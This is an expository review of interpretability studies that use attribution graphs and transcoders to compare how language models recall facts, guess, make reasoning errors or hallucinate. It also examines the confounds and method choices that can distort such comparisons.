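The forum post on Gemma 2 2B covered five pairs of names. Other researchers have calculated graph statistics for hundreds or thousands of outputs, but most grouped the outputs by whether the model was right, which is much easier to check than whether it has stored a fact. Their tasks include arithmetic, logic, and questions about documents or pictures, and none of the researchers separated recalled facts from guesses.

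Grouping answers by whether they are correct can shrink or reverse the difference between recall and guessing. Suppose, as an invented example, that the effective number of features is always 20 when a model recalls an answer and 30 when it guesses. If 90% of its correct answers come from recall and 10% from lucky guesses, the correct answers average 21. If 60% of its wrong answers come from guesses and 40% from recalling false associations it learned in training, the wrong answers average 26. The difference between the groups is then 5, rather than the 10 between recall and guessing. If every wrong answer came from a false association, the wrong answers would average 20, slightly less than the correct ones.

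### Errors in step-by-step reasoning

The study with the most graphs is by Zhao and colleagues, who call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve three kinds of problem step by step: Boolean expressions (combinations of "true" and "false"), single-digit arithmetic, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They drew an attribution graph for each step, pruned it to keep 80% of the influence, and calculated its statistics. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

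A larger Llama model judged whether each step was correct. On the Boolean and arithmetic tasks, a program also checked the steps, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. They also discarded everything after the first error in a solution, because a later step can be a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step.

The table gives the AUROC for each task, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect:

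| Task | Steps | Share wrong | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.87 | 58.81 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.47 | 76.45 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.17 | 62.55 |

The other methods included the probability of the top token, the entropy of the output and classifiers trained directly on the model's internal activations. The classifiers did surprisingly badly, with an AUROC of about 54 on arithmetic. The graph statistics come largely from the same activations, so the activations probably contained the information and the classifiers failed to extract it.

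Even a score of 92.47 is less useful in practice than it sounds, because errors are rare. To catch 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps, the graph classifier also has to flag 37% of the correct ones. In 10,000 steps, of which about 120 are wrong, it would catch about 114 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a scientific instrument, not a practical error checker.

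Differences in expression length could also inflate the result. The model's final answers were right for 86.8% of arithmetic expressions with five operators and 52.8% of those with ten. Longer expressions also have larger graphs, so a classifier might detect errors partly by detecting length. However, when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operators separately, the graph classifier kept a clear lead at each length.

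### How much comes from the graph's structure

Some of the classifier's inputs have little to do with structure. One family of statistics contains node counts, but also the probability of the top token and the entropy of the output. A second describes the nodes: their influence, their activations and their distribution over layers. Only the third describes how the nodes connect, with measures such as density, path length and hubs. Zhao and colleagues removed each family in turn on the arithmetic task:

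| Statistics used | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.1% |
| Without counts and output statistics | 89.62 | 44.5% |
| Without node statistics | 88.31 | 49.1% |
| Without connections | 90.89 | 39.2% |

Removing all the connection statistics lowered performance by only 1.6 points. However, these statistics were not tested alone, and they overlap with the other groups, since graphs with more nodes also have more edges. They might therefore predict errors fairly well alone but add little to the other statistics.

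In the second row, the classifier still reached 89.62 without the probability, the entropy and the node counts, compared with 60.03 for entropy alone. This helps rule out the simpler explanation that the classifier mainly measures how uncertain the model is.

For the word problems, the paper plots five statistics, including density and the number of active features. All five differ between correct and wrong steps, and the researchers describe the effects as medium to large. But when they discuss the plots, they don't say whether wrong steps have more or fewer active features, or denser or sparser graphs.

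When Zhao and colleagues compressed all the statistics into two dimensions, the wrong steps fell inside the region covered by the correct ones, and part of that region contained only correct steps. They infer that some computational patterns occur only in correct reasoning. The difference in sample size could also explain this result. The GSM8K data has about fourteen correct steps for every wrong one, and a small sample will usually cover a smaller area than a large one even when both come from the same distribution.

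### When the graph is drawn

The main results use graphs drawn at the last token of each finished step. An attribution graph traces how the model produces the next token, so after a step such as "7 * 14 = 98" it traces the token that follows "98". If a step contains a mistake, the mistake is already in the text by that point. The graph may reflect the computation that produced the mistake, or the model's processing of a calculation that looks wrong.

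Zhao and colleagues also drew graphs at the last token of the previous step, before the model had started writing the step being checked. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on the Boolean task, but hardly changed on GSM8K (from 70.17 to 70.32). They suggest that the signs of an error are most complete once the model has finished the step.

The earlier graphs are more relevant to the mechanism because they come before the mistake and so can't include a reaction to it. But they could still differ depending on whether the next step is hard or easy, even when the model gets the hard step right. Neither position shows the point at which the model produces the wrong number.

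### Moving the classifier to another task

If errors had a common shape, a classifier trained on one task should work on another. Zhao and colleagues tested this with the same model, transcoders and statistics throughout:

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
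| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than chance on the word problems, although those problems also involve arithmetic. The two scores below 50 mean the classifier ranked steps slightly in the wrong order, so some signs of an error in Boolean expressions may be signs of a correct step in word problems. Training on all three tasks gave good results on arithmetic and GSM8K, but this shows only that one classifier can learn several patterns.

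### Correcting single errors

Zhao and colleagues used the graphs to correct a mistake in two cases. In one, the model was evaluating (7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 14 by 7, when it should have added 7 first. The classifier flagged the step, and its most important inputs indicated an unusually active feature in a late layer. The researchers traced this to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 and went on to reach the correct answer, 147.

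In the other case, the model evaluated (−(5 + (4 * 9))) as −42 because it subtracted 41 from −1. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it multiply 41 by −1 instead and give the correct answer, −41.

These interventions show that the two features can change what the model does next, but they are weaker evidence about graph shape. A multiplication feature in the last layer acts directly on the output, so suppressing it makes the model less likely to write a multiplication, whatever led it to choose multiplication. The researchers also chose these features by their meaning. They changed one feature's activation and did not test whether making a graph denser or less concentrated would prevent an error. Two successes also don't establish a success rate, and the paper calls the experiments a proof of concept.

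### Answers from retrieved documents

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* studies a task closer to factual question answering, but the facts come from documents in the prompt. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, three benchmarks that require combining information from several passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers, and the researchers selected 500 correct and 500 wrong ones from each benchmark.

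They added up the edges between features by token position, so each node in their graphs represents a token at one layer and not a single feature. On all three benchmarks, the graphs differed in the same ways:

| Measure | Wrong answers compared with correct ones |
|---|---|
| Longest path | Shorter |
| Average degree | Lower |
| Density | Lower |
| Groups of three nodes with no edges between them | More common |
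| Groups in which two nodes feed a third | Less common |
| Highest PageRank of any node | Higher |

The researchers conclude that correct answers come from deeper and more evenly distributed computation. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18), while wrong answers involved more in the early layers. Qwen3 8B gave similar results. The paper shows these differences in radar plots without effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the graphs for correct and wrong answers overlap.

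The six measures aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker support than it sounds. For graphs with the same number of nodes, average degree and density are the same measure on different scales. Adding an edge raises both. It can also lengthen the longest path but never shorten it, and can reduce the number of unconnected groups of three nodes but never increase it. Most of the pattern could therefore come from the graphs of correct answers having more edges. If the edges in those graphs are stronger overall and the researchers kept only edges above a fixed strength, the graphs would look deeper even if the model took no extra steps.

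The paper also interprets one of the measures inconsistently. It defines a "branch" as two nodes feeding the same third node, which combines information, but later treats the higher number of branches in correct answers as a sign that information is spreading out.

The researchers then trained a neural network to recognise wrong answers from their graphs, using 500 graphs from each benchmark for training and validation and another 500 for testing. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than when Llama judged its own answers. This gain can't be attributed to graph structure alone because the network, unlike Llama, learned from labelled examples. The network also received the strength of each edge and whether each token belonged to the question, the documents or the answer.

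In another experiment, the researchers mixed relevant and irrelevant passages for 667 questions. Graphs for right answers had stronger edges among the words of the question, especially in early layers, while graphs for wrong answers had stronger edges from the question to parts of the answer that matched the passages. The researchers interpret the pattern for wrong answers as the model copying text that resembles the question without working out what the question means.

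The researchers tested the idea by changing the model's attention. In early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers out of 667. This suggests that attention to the question helps the model answer correctly. It doesn't show that a deeper graph helps, because the intervention changed attention between types of token rather than directly changing the depth of the computation.

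### Answers about pictures

The images in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* play the same role as the documents, since the model is supposed to find its answer in them. The questions come from HaloQuest, a benchmark for visual hallucination. The paper gives the following averages for Gemma 3 4B's 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers:

| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated | Change |
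|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth (nodes) | 3.1382 | 3.1293 | −0.3% |
| Layers spanned | 32.2984 | 32.3369 | +0.1% |
| Distance between tokens* | 69.5565 | 64.4596 | −7.3% |
| Entropy of feature activations* | 3.7479 | 3.7052 | −1.1% |
| Share of the most active feature* | 0.0502 | 0.0531 | +5.8% |

Asterisks mark differences that the researchers report as significant at p < 0.01. Path depth and the number of layers are almost identical in the two groups. Hallucinated answers draw on slightly closer tokens and are slightly more concentrated on a few features.

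The entropy here measures how evenly activation is spread over the features, not the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the researchers used natural logarithms, the averages correspond to about 42 equally active features for correct answers and 41 for hallucinated ones. The difference is tiny, and the table doesn't show the variation within each group.

A simple classifier using all five measures reached an AUROC of 0.68 (68 on the scale used above), compared with 0.55 for random guessing in the same test. Its balanced accuracy, which counts both groups equally, was 60%. The distance between tokens contributed most to its predictions. This distance may depend on answer length, because the words at the end of a long answer are further from the image. If Gemma's correct answers tended to be longer, they would show greater distances for that reason alone.

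The researchers describe the results as preliminary. There were only 50 correct answers, so each of the five test sets in their cross-validation would contain about ten of them.

### One extra word in a factual question

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, made models less accurate by adding a single word to the end of a question. They used 900 questions with one-word or whole-number answers, a third of them from GSM8K. The rest, from ARC-Easy (school science) and MMLU (many academic subjects), are the closest to factual recall of any questions in the five studies. The added words included "please", "banana" and strong insults, and each model had to answer with a single token.

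On the ARC-Easy questions, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 39.7% to 25.8% with a random word and to 29.3% with the strongest insults. So the drop doesn't depend on the word being offensive. Much of it may come from the answer format, since the effects were smaller and mostly not significant when the models could answer freely.

For the internal analysis, the researchers drew graphs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. For each question, they ranked features by how much their activation varied with the added word. They called the most stable quarter "core" and the most variable quarter "variant". The averages on ARC-Easy were:

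| | No added word | Random word | Strong insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core activation | 0.280 | 0.190 | 0.172 |
| Core influence | 3.404 | 2.519 | 2.580 |
| Variant activation | 0.051 | 0.130 | 0.134 |
| Variant influence | 0.856 | 1.324 | 1.458 |

With a strong insult, the activation of variant features rose by 163% and their influence by 70%. But individual features vary so much that the standardised effects are very small. Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation, was about 0.10 for activation and 0.07 for influence. No effect on ARC-Easy had a d above 0.11.

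The rise in variant features' activation is also partly built into the method. A feature for "banana" is inactive on the original question and becomes active when someone adds the word, so it will tend to count as variant. The most active features did match the added words. Influence is a fairer test because the researchers selected the features by activation alone. The groups were much more alike in influence, which changed by an average of 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen ones and 49% for variant ones. On MMLU, adding random words or mild insults even reduced the influence of variant features.

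Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the extra word redirects computation away from the features that answer the question. The graphs may exaggerate this shift, because they include at most 1,024 features, and Gemma 2 2B had more than 5,000 active even on the short Jordan prompt. Features for the new word could push other features out of the graph even if the model uses those features as much as before.

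The researchers compared prompts with and without an extra word, so their comparison doesn't show how graphs of right and wrong answers differ. A prompt with "banana" at the end will activate banana features whether or not the model still answers correctly. To connect the graphs to the errors, the researchers would have to compare the altered prompts the model still got right with those it now got wrong.

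### How much of the model a prediction needs

All the graphs so far depend on transcoders. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, avoided them by dividing the original model into its own parts. Their nodes are the model's internal states at each token and layer. The edges are the contributions of MLP layers and attention heads, along with the connections that carry each state forward unchanged. Starting from the output, they worked backwards and kept only the edges whose contributions were larger than a threshold. They set all the others to zero and compared the new output probabilities q with the original ones p:

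error = ½ Σ |p − q|

The sum runs over all tokens. If the full model gives two sports 80% and 20% and the reduced model gives them 50% each, the error is 0.3. Repeating this with 15 thresholds produces a curve of the error against the share of edges kept, and the area under the curve is the computation density. If the error falls linearly from 1 with no edges to 0 with all of them, the density is 0.5. If it falls linearly to 0 with only 10% of the edges, the density is 0.05.

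The researchers tested 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. On average, the error fell roughly linearly as edges were added, so no small set of edges accounted for most of the drop. With 30% of its edges, OLMo 2 7B could typically reproduce only the top 20% of the probability distribution, which is enough to get the most likely token right but not the alternatives.

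This is a particular problem for uncertain completions. On the Batkin prompt, a graph that explained only the top token, "golf", would leave out 88% of the probability.

Less predictable tokens tended to require more of the model. Density correlated positively with output entropy in all 13 models, but the correlations were weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.28. Even the strongest correlation means that entropy accounts for only about 8% of the variation in density. One passage with a density of 0.8, about the history of mathematics in economics, broke off after "Then", where many continuations are possible.

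In a second experiment, the researchers had five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 prompts and measured the density for each word. Rarer words had higher density. In three of the models, density also fell as the context grew longer, while in the other two it stayed fairly level. Different models tended to have high density on the same passages, with an average correlation of 0.48, which suggests that density depends partly on the text itself.

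The vision-language study reports a similar result from transcoders. In 10,000 image captions, words that occurred fewer than 20 times activated an average of 49.4 features per layer, compared with 35.4 for common words. Two very different methods therefore link rare words to more widely spread computation. However, the vision-language study counted features on the rare word itself, while Kervadec and colleagues measured the computation involved in predicting one.

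The density measure has weaknesses. In OLMo 2 7B, the selected edges worked better than random sets of the same size, but a better selection method might find smaller sets that work just as well. Setting edges to zero can also put the model into states it never normally reaches. The researchers didn't record whether the predictions were correct, so their results only concern predictability.

### Does any pattern recur?

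The three studies that report a direction for depth, concentration or density can be set side by side:

| Study | Comparison | Depth | Spread of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* | Wrong with correct answers | Shallower | More concentrated, fewer connections |
| *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding* | Hallucinated with correct answers | About the same | Slightly more concentrated |
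| Kervadec and colleagues | Less with more predictable tokens | Not measured | More edges needed |

Concentration is the only graph statistic that differed in the same direction for wrong answers in both studies. This is weak evidence, because two studies would agree on a direction half the time by chance. They also measured concentration differently, one using the PageRank of token positions and the other using the activation of features. Depth differed between right and wrong answers in only one of the studies.

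The third row can be consistent with the first two even if wrong answers are often uncertain, because the number of edges needed to reproduce an output is a different measure from the number of edges in a pruned graph. A model can also be confidently wrong, and a token can be hard to predict without any answer being wrong, as with the passage that ended in "Then".

Wrong answers repeatedly have more concentrated graphs than correct ones. One would expect the opposite if recall works through a few strong features and guessing combines many weak ones. The tasks may explain the difference. A HotpotQA question requires the model to combine several passages, so a shallow graph centred on a few tokens may show that the model used only one of them and therefore answered wrongly. Recalling Michael Jordan's sport does not require combining passages, so a correct answer could easily have a short, concentrated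 graph.

The transfer results support the same conclusion. The classifier from Zhao and colleagues lost most of its accuracy when transferred between arithmetic expressions and word problems within a single model, and those two tasks are more similar to each other than either is to factual recall.

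## Other causes of a difference in shape

Prompts about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin differ in more than whether the model has stored a fact about the person. Famous names appear more often in the text used to train the transcoder, they tend to take fewer tokens, and the model tends to be more confident about what follows them. These differences all correlate with fame, so averaging over more pairs of names wouldn't remove them. The software settings and the type of transcoder can also change a graph's shape, even when the prompt stays the same.

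### Tokens in the name

Tokenisers build their vocabularies from the strings that occur most often in text. A common surname is therefore likely to be a single token, while a rare one of the same length tends to be split into pieces. The tokeniser for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied marks capital letters with a special token, so an acronym can take up more positions than the same letters in lower case.

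An extra token may explain most of the additional features in the Batkin graph. It also adds one error node for each layer (26 in Gemma 2 2B) and can change which layers the features are in. The model has to combine the tokens of a split name before it can respond to the whole name, whether or not it knows the person, so more activity in early layers may only mean that the name was split into three tokens.

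### How many answers the graph covers

A graph has more output nodes when the model is less certain, because by default it includes enough nodes to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. *Circuit Tracing* describes the 95% threshold as arbitrary and reports that fewer than three tokens were enough to reach it in the cases studied.

Uncertain completions can require more output nodes. On the acronym prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", the 18-layer model gave "DAG" a probability of 99.2%, so the graph has one output node. On the Batkin prompt, Gemma 2 2B gave no token more than 12.1%. Seven tokens can therefore cover at most 85% of the probability, so the graph needs at least eight output nodes.

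A graph looks more diffuse with even two equally likely answers, and much more diffuse with ten. Suppose that every possible answer gets half of its input from its own feature and 10% from each of five shared features, such as those for naming a sport. Suppose also that a single answer has 95% of the probability on one prompt, while ten answers have 9.5% each on the other.

| | One likely answer | Ten equally likely answers |
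|---|---|---|
| Output nodes | 1 | 10 |
| Features in the graph | 6 | 15 |
| Features kept at 80% | 4 | 11 |
| Effective number of features | 3.3 | 13.3 |

The second graph looks four times as diffuse, even though each answer depends on its features in exactly the same way on both prompts. This reflects a real difference, since the model spreads probability over more answers, but the entropy already shows that. A model that can recall the fact could also produce the same pattern, because there are ten ways to continue the sentence.

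The limit of ten output nodes also leaves part of a flat distribution out of the graph. On the Dallas prompt, Gemma's ten nodes cover at most 83% of the probability, and the graph omits everything that promotes the remaining tokens.

Hanna and colleagues explain that researchers can trace back from the difference between two logits, such as "basketball" minus "football", as well as from one output at a time. When they use the difference, every graph has a single target, however widely the model spreads its probability.

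### Where pruning stops

The table shows how strongly the pruning threshold affects graph size. The second and third columns come from Ameisen and colleagues, who pruned the graph of one acronym prompt in four ways. The last two columns describe two invented graphs. Graph A has one feature with 70% of the influence and thirty with 1% each, and graph B has ten features with 10% each.

| Threshold | Nodes in the acronym graph | Completeness | Features in graph A | Features in graph B |
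|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 26 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 | 11 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 | 1 | 7 |

The acronym graph has almost nine times as many nodes at the loosest threshold as at the strictest. This matters because changing the threshold doesn't change all graphs in proportion. Graph A has fewer features than graph B at 0.7 and more at every other setting. A study could therefore find larger graphs for unknown names at one threshold and smaller ones at another.

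Published graphs don't all use the same threshold either. Hanna and colleagues' paper links to a Dallas graph that opens at 0.6 and a Spanish version of the Jordan graph that opens at 0.7, while their library's default is 0.8. Anyone who compared the graphs by counting the nodes on the screen would be comparing the settings as well as the prompts.

### Path length and the type of transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path length of 2.3 on the Copenhagen analogy with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. The model and the prompt were the same, so the whole difference comes from the transcoders.

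Much of the difference in shape comes from the model repeatedly amplifying information that would otherwise fade in the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders need a new Copenhagen feature for each round of amplification, which produces the chain of seven. A single cross-layer feature can write all of these contributions.

The type of graph could easily create what looks like a difference between recall and guessing. A famous name may have strong features in many layers because the model keeps amplifying information about the person. If the features for an unknown name fade after a few layers, per-layer graphs will show longer paths for the famous one, even if the model takes no more steps to reach its answer. Cross-layer graphs of the same two prompts might show no difference.

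Long chains are also more likely to break. If the dictionary lacks a feature for one link, the path can't be traced back past that point, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call "chain-breaking". A modest difference in the dictionary's coverage can therefore produce a large difference between per-layer graphs. If each link had a 5% chance of being missing for a famous name and a 20% chance for an unfamiliar one, a chain of seven features would be complete 70% of the time for the famous name and 21% of the time for the unfamiliar one. A single cross-layer feature would be present 95% and 80% of the time.

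### Names that the transcoder reconstructs badly

Features are likely to cover rare names less well than common ones. Ameisen and colleagues note that their dictionaries are too small to contain a feature for every concept the model might know. The problem was severe for the jailbreak with scrambled spelling, but they didn't test rare names.

The effect on path length would probably be small. Suppose the paths are the same even mix of two-step and four-step paths as before, with a true average of 3. If error nodes supply 10% of each node's input for the known name and 30% for the unknown one, the measured averages are 2.9 and 2.7. The replacement score would differ much more, at 0.73 for the known name and 0.37 for the unknown one. A low replacement score for invented names could therefore arise simply because the transcoder was rarely trained on names like them.

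Errors may also make a graph look too concentrated. A transcoder is trained to reconstruct each MLP output from few features. If the model does combine many weak signals when it guesses, those are the signals the transcoder is most likely to drop, and they end up in the error nodes. Pruning can add to this effect. In the pseudocode from Ameisen and colleagues, error nodes count towards the 80% threshold like any other node, so a few large ones can take up much of it and leave less room for features.

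Guesses are expected to have more diffuse graphs, but both effects work in the opposite direction. Reconstruction errors could therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one.

### Frozen attention

A standard graph shows what information moved to the end of the prompt but not why. This can distort a comparison even when the features on the name are identical. Suppose the features on a name would add 6 to the answer's logit if an attention head gave the name its full attention, and the path from "plays" and "sport" always adds 2. With 60% of the head's attention, the name contributes 3.6, or 64% of the total. With 20%, it contributes 1.2, or 38%. The second graph would look more like a generic guess, but nothing in it would explain the change. Such a difference in attention is likely in Gemma 2 2B, where Ferrando and colleagues found heads that attend more to known names.

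The omission matters even more in an example from Ameisen and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year World War II ended and gave it three options, of which (B), 1945, was correct. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the question, but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, which is the factual part of the task. They report many cases in which frozen attention makes their graphs "essentially useless".

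Anthropic returned to the problem four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by splitting up the score that a head gives to each earlier position. The score depends on the residual stream at the position that receives the information (the query, q) and at the position that may supply it (the key, k):

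score = qᵀ W k

W is a fixed matrix for each head. If q is a sum of features with activations aᵢ and vectors vᵢ, and k is a sum of features with activations bⱼ and vectors uⱼ, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W uⱼ) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

These terms are the QK attributions. A large one means a feature at the receiving position and a feature at the source together strongly increased the head's attention to the source. The researchers also calculate head loadings, which measure how much each head contributed to an edge.

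For the question about World War II, the researchers found that the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option. These heads generally tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. In the story about Aunt Sally, the heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted typical names for aunts instead. On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "small", suppressing "opposite" features at the position receiving the information made the model predict synonyms.

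These three examples don't compare a known name with an unknown one, but the method could. If a recognition feature on "Jordan" causes heads to attend to the name, that feature should be among the largest terms for those heads, and the corresponding term for "Batkin" should be small or negative.

The method explains a head's score for each position, but the attention a position receives also depends on the scores of all the other positions, and finding the ones that matter still takes manual work. Kamath and colleagues also had to replace the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, because the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With this change, effects that pass through an MLP are no longer linear, and edges run only between neighbouring layers. Every complete path from a token to the output therefore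 has the same number of steps, so path length can no longer distinguish one prompt from another.

### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

Even a complete graph might describe the replacement model better than it describes the original model. The best general evidence against this is the rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the measured effects of switching features off. In the examples that Ameisen and colleagues plotted, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

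To compare the two groups, though, the graphs have to match the model about equally well in both. An average of 0.72 could hide a much better match for familiar names than for invented ones. Ameisen and colleagues don't report the match separately for each group, and 20 prompts would hardly be enough to do so.

After a perturbation, the local replacement model also matched the direction of the original model's change better than its size. The size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation is responsible, because the original model recalculates its rescaling after a perturbation while the local replacement model keeps the old values.

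Switching to per-layer transcoders doesn't solve the problem. They matched the direction of the changes about as well as cross-layer transcoders and had smaller errors one layer later, but in the largest versions these errors grew slightly faster. So if guessing does take more steps than recall, the graphs of guesses will also be less reliable.

### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer graph may have left out an interaction that happens in the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, listed for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that such omissions are systematic and that the training objective encourages them. A forum post with the same title describes the experiments, which began as a one-week research sprint.

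The researchers built a tiny model with two MLP layers and set its weights by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model takes four true-or-false inputs, a, b, c and d, and checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. The first layer tests each condition, and the second combines the results. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

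The transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly using eight features in the first layer as a lookup table, and none in the second. Four features each recognised one of the four combinations that make the whole statement true, and the other four detected that one of the conditions had failed. A graph based on this transcoder would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, although the model's second layer can't work without the results of the first. Per-layer transcoders found both steps, because their first-layer features can't write to the second layer.

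The sparsity penalty explains this. Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds very little to the penalty, because Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined end to end into one vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 if they belong to one feature, but a total length of 4 if they belong to four separate features. Early features that write to many layers therefore incur a smaller penalty than a series of features that follow the model's own steps.

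Real language models show signs of the same tendency. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, almost all the direct contribution to the most likely token came from the first two layers with Hanna and Piotrowski's cross-layer transcoder, but it was spread evenly over the layers with the per-layer transcoders from Gemma Scope. This evidence is indirect, because a feature that really persists from the first layer to the last would look the same as a shortcut.

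The most relevant example for factual recall is a memorised phrase from the MIT software licence. Gemma 2 2B continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph contains features that promote forms of "sell" and features that promote present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The verb features were also active outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the cross-layer graph. The model therefore appears to combine general grammar with a stored phrase in the per-layer graph, but to look up the phrase directly in the cross-layer graph.

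If the argument is right, transcoder training could itself produce the difference that researchers hope to find. "Michael Jordan" and basketball appear together many times in the training data, so learning a shortcut from one to the other improves the transcoder. A shortcut for Michael Batkin would not help in the same way. The Jordan graph would then be short and concentrated even if the model went through the same steps for both names. However, one of the researchers mentions, as an unexplained finding, that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorised sequences, which is hard to reconcile with this prediction.

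One reader of the post wanted to see the toy transcoder tested on inputs other than the 16 it was trained on, since that reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new cases. The reply was that two models can agree on every input while calculating in different ways, so correct predictions don't establish that the steps are right, and a comparison of graph shapes depends on the steps. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder had missed one feature, and the researchers said they were working on more cases.

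A third reader had tried the most promising of the proposed remedies, penalising each layer's decoder vectors separately, in cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3. This made little difference to how active features were distributed over the layers, so the joint length may be only part of the cause.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a response, although the post's acknowledgements thank Michael Hanna and Joshua Batson, who both worked on the original tools, for their feedback. The researchers concede that a hand-built model with 16 inputs may not resemble a real one. They also accept that, in the licence example, the cross-layer graph could be correct and the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

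### Which graphs get published

Lindsey and colleagues published cases from the roughly one quarter of prompts that gave them satisfying insight. If simple graphs are easier to understand, the published ones will be simpler than average. Suppose the effective number of features is 10, 20, 30 or 40 equally often, both for recalled facts and for guesses, so that each averages 25. If researchers publish only the most concentrated quarter of their recall graphs and compare them with an unselected set of guesses, recall will average 10 and guessing will still average 25.

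Recall graphs are more likely to be selected this way, because researchers know what a good one should contain. A graph with a Texas feature between Dallas and Austin is an obvious success. Researchers don't expect any particular step between Michael Batkin and golf, so it is much harder to tell whether a graph has captured the guess.

Ameisen and colleagues disclose other choices that affect what readers see. They concentrated on cases where attention was not the main part of the computation. In their diagrams, they often left out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that identify a prompt as a maths problem, and they deliberately didn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the remaining features explain. When they tested groups of features, they tried several ranges of layers and generally reported the range with the largest effect.

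These are reasonable ways to illustrate a mechanism. But a known and an unknown name are most likely to share the features that respond to the type of question, so leaving those features out can make two similar graphs look quite different.

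## Designing a comparison that tests mechanism

Researchers can remove or measure most of the other causes of a difference in graph shape if they plan for them before drawing any graphs. They first need to label which prompts the model answers from a stored fact and which it answers by guessing. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* and most other studies of graph statistics rely on correctness instead, which is a poor substitute because a correct answer can be a guess. If a model says that Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden, it may have stored her birthplace, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name.

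### Sorting prompts by type of answer

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the Lindgren example to introduce PrISM, a method that sorts a model's completions into four types. It applies three tests:

1. Is the completion the right type of answer? After "was born in", the name of a place passes and "the" fails.
2. Does it survive rewording? A completion counts as confident if it is among the model's top three tokens for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. A guess appears for only one.
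3. Could a surface cue explain it? The answer may overlap with the name, the model may associate the name with a country, or the wording may produce the same answer when "He" or "She" replaces the name.

PrISM also uses Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model is likely to have stored facts about the subject. These are the types for GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters:

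| Type | Selection | Example | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject, confident and correct, no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" Singapore | 1,322 |
| Heuristic recall | Invented subject, confident, one type of cue found | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" Ukraine | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | Little-known subject, right type of answer, not confident | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" Russia | 3,282 |
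| Generic text | Wikipedia sentence that doesn't ask for a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" singles | 1,000 |

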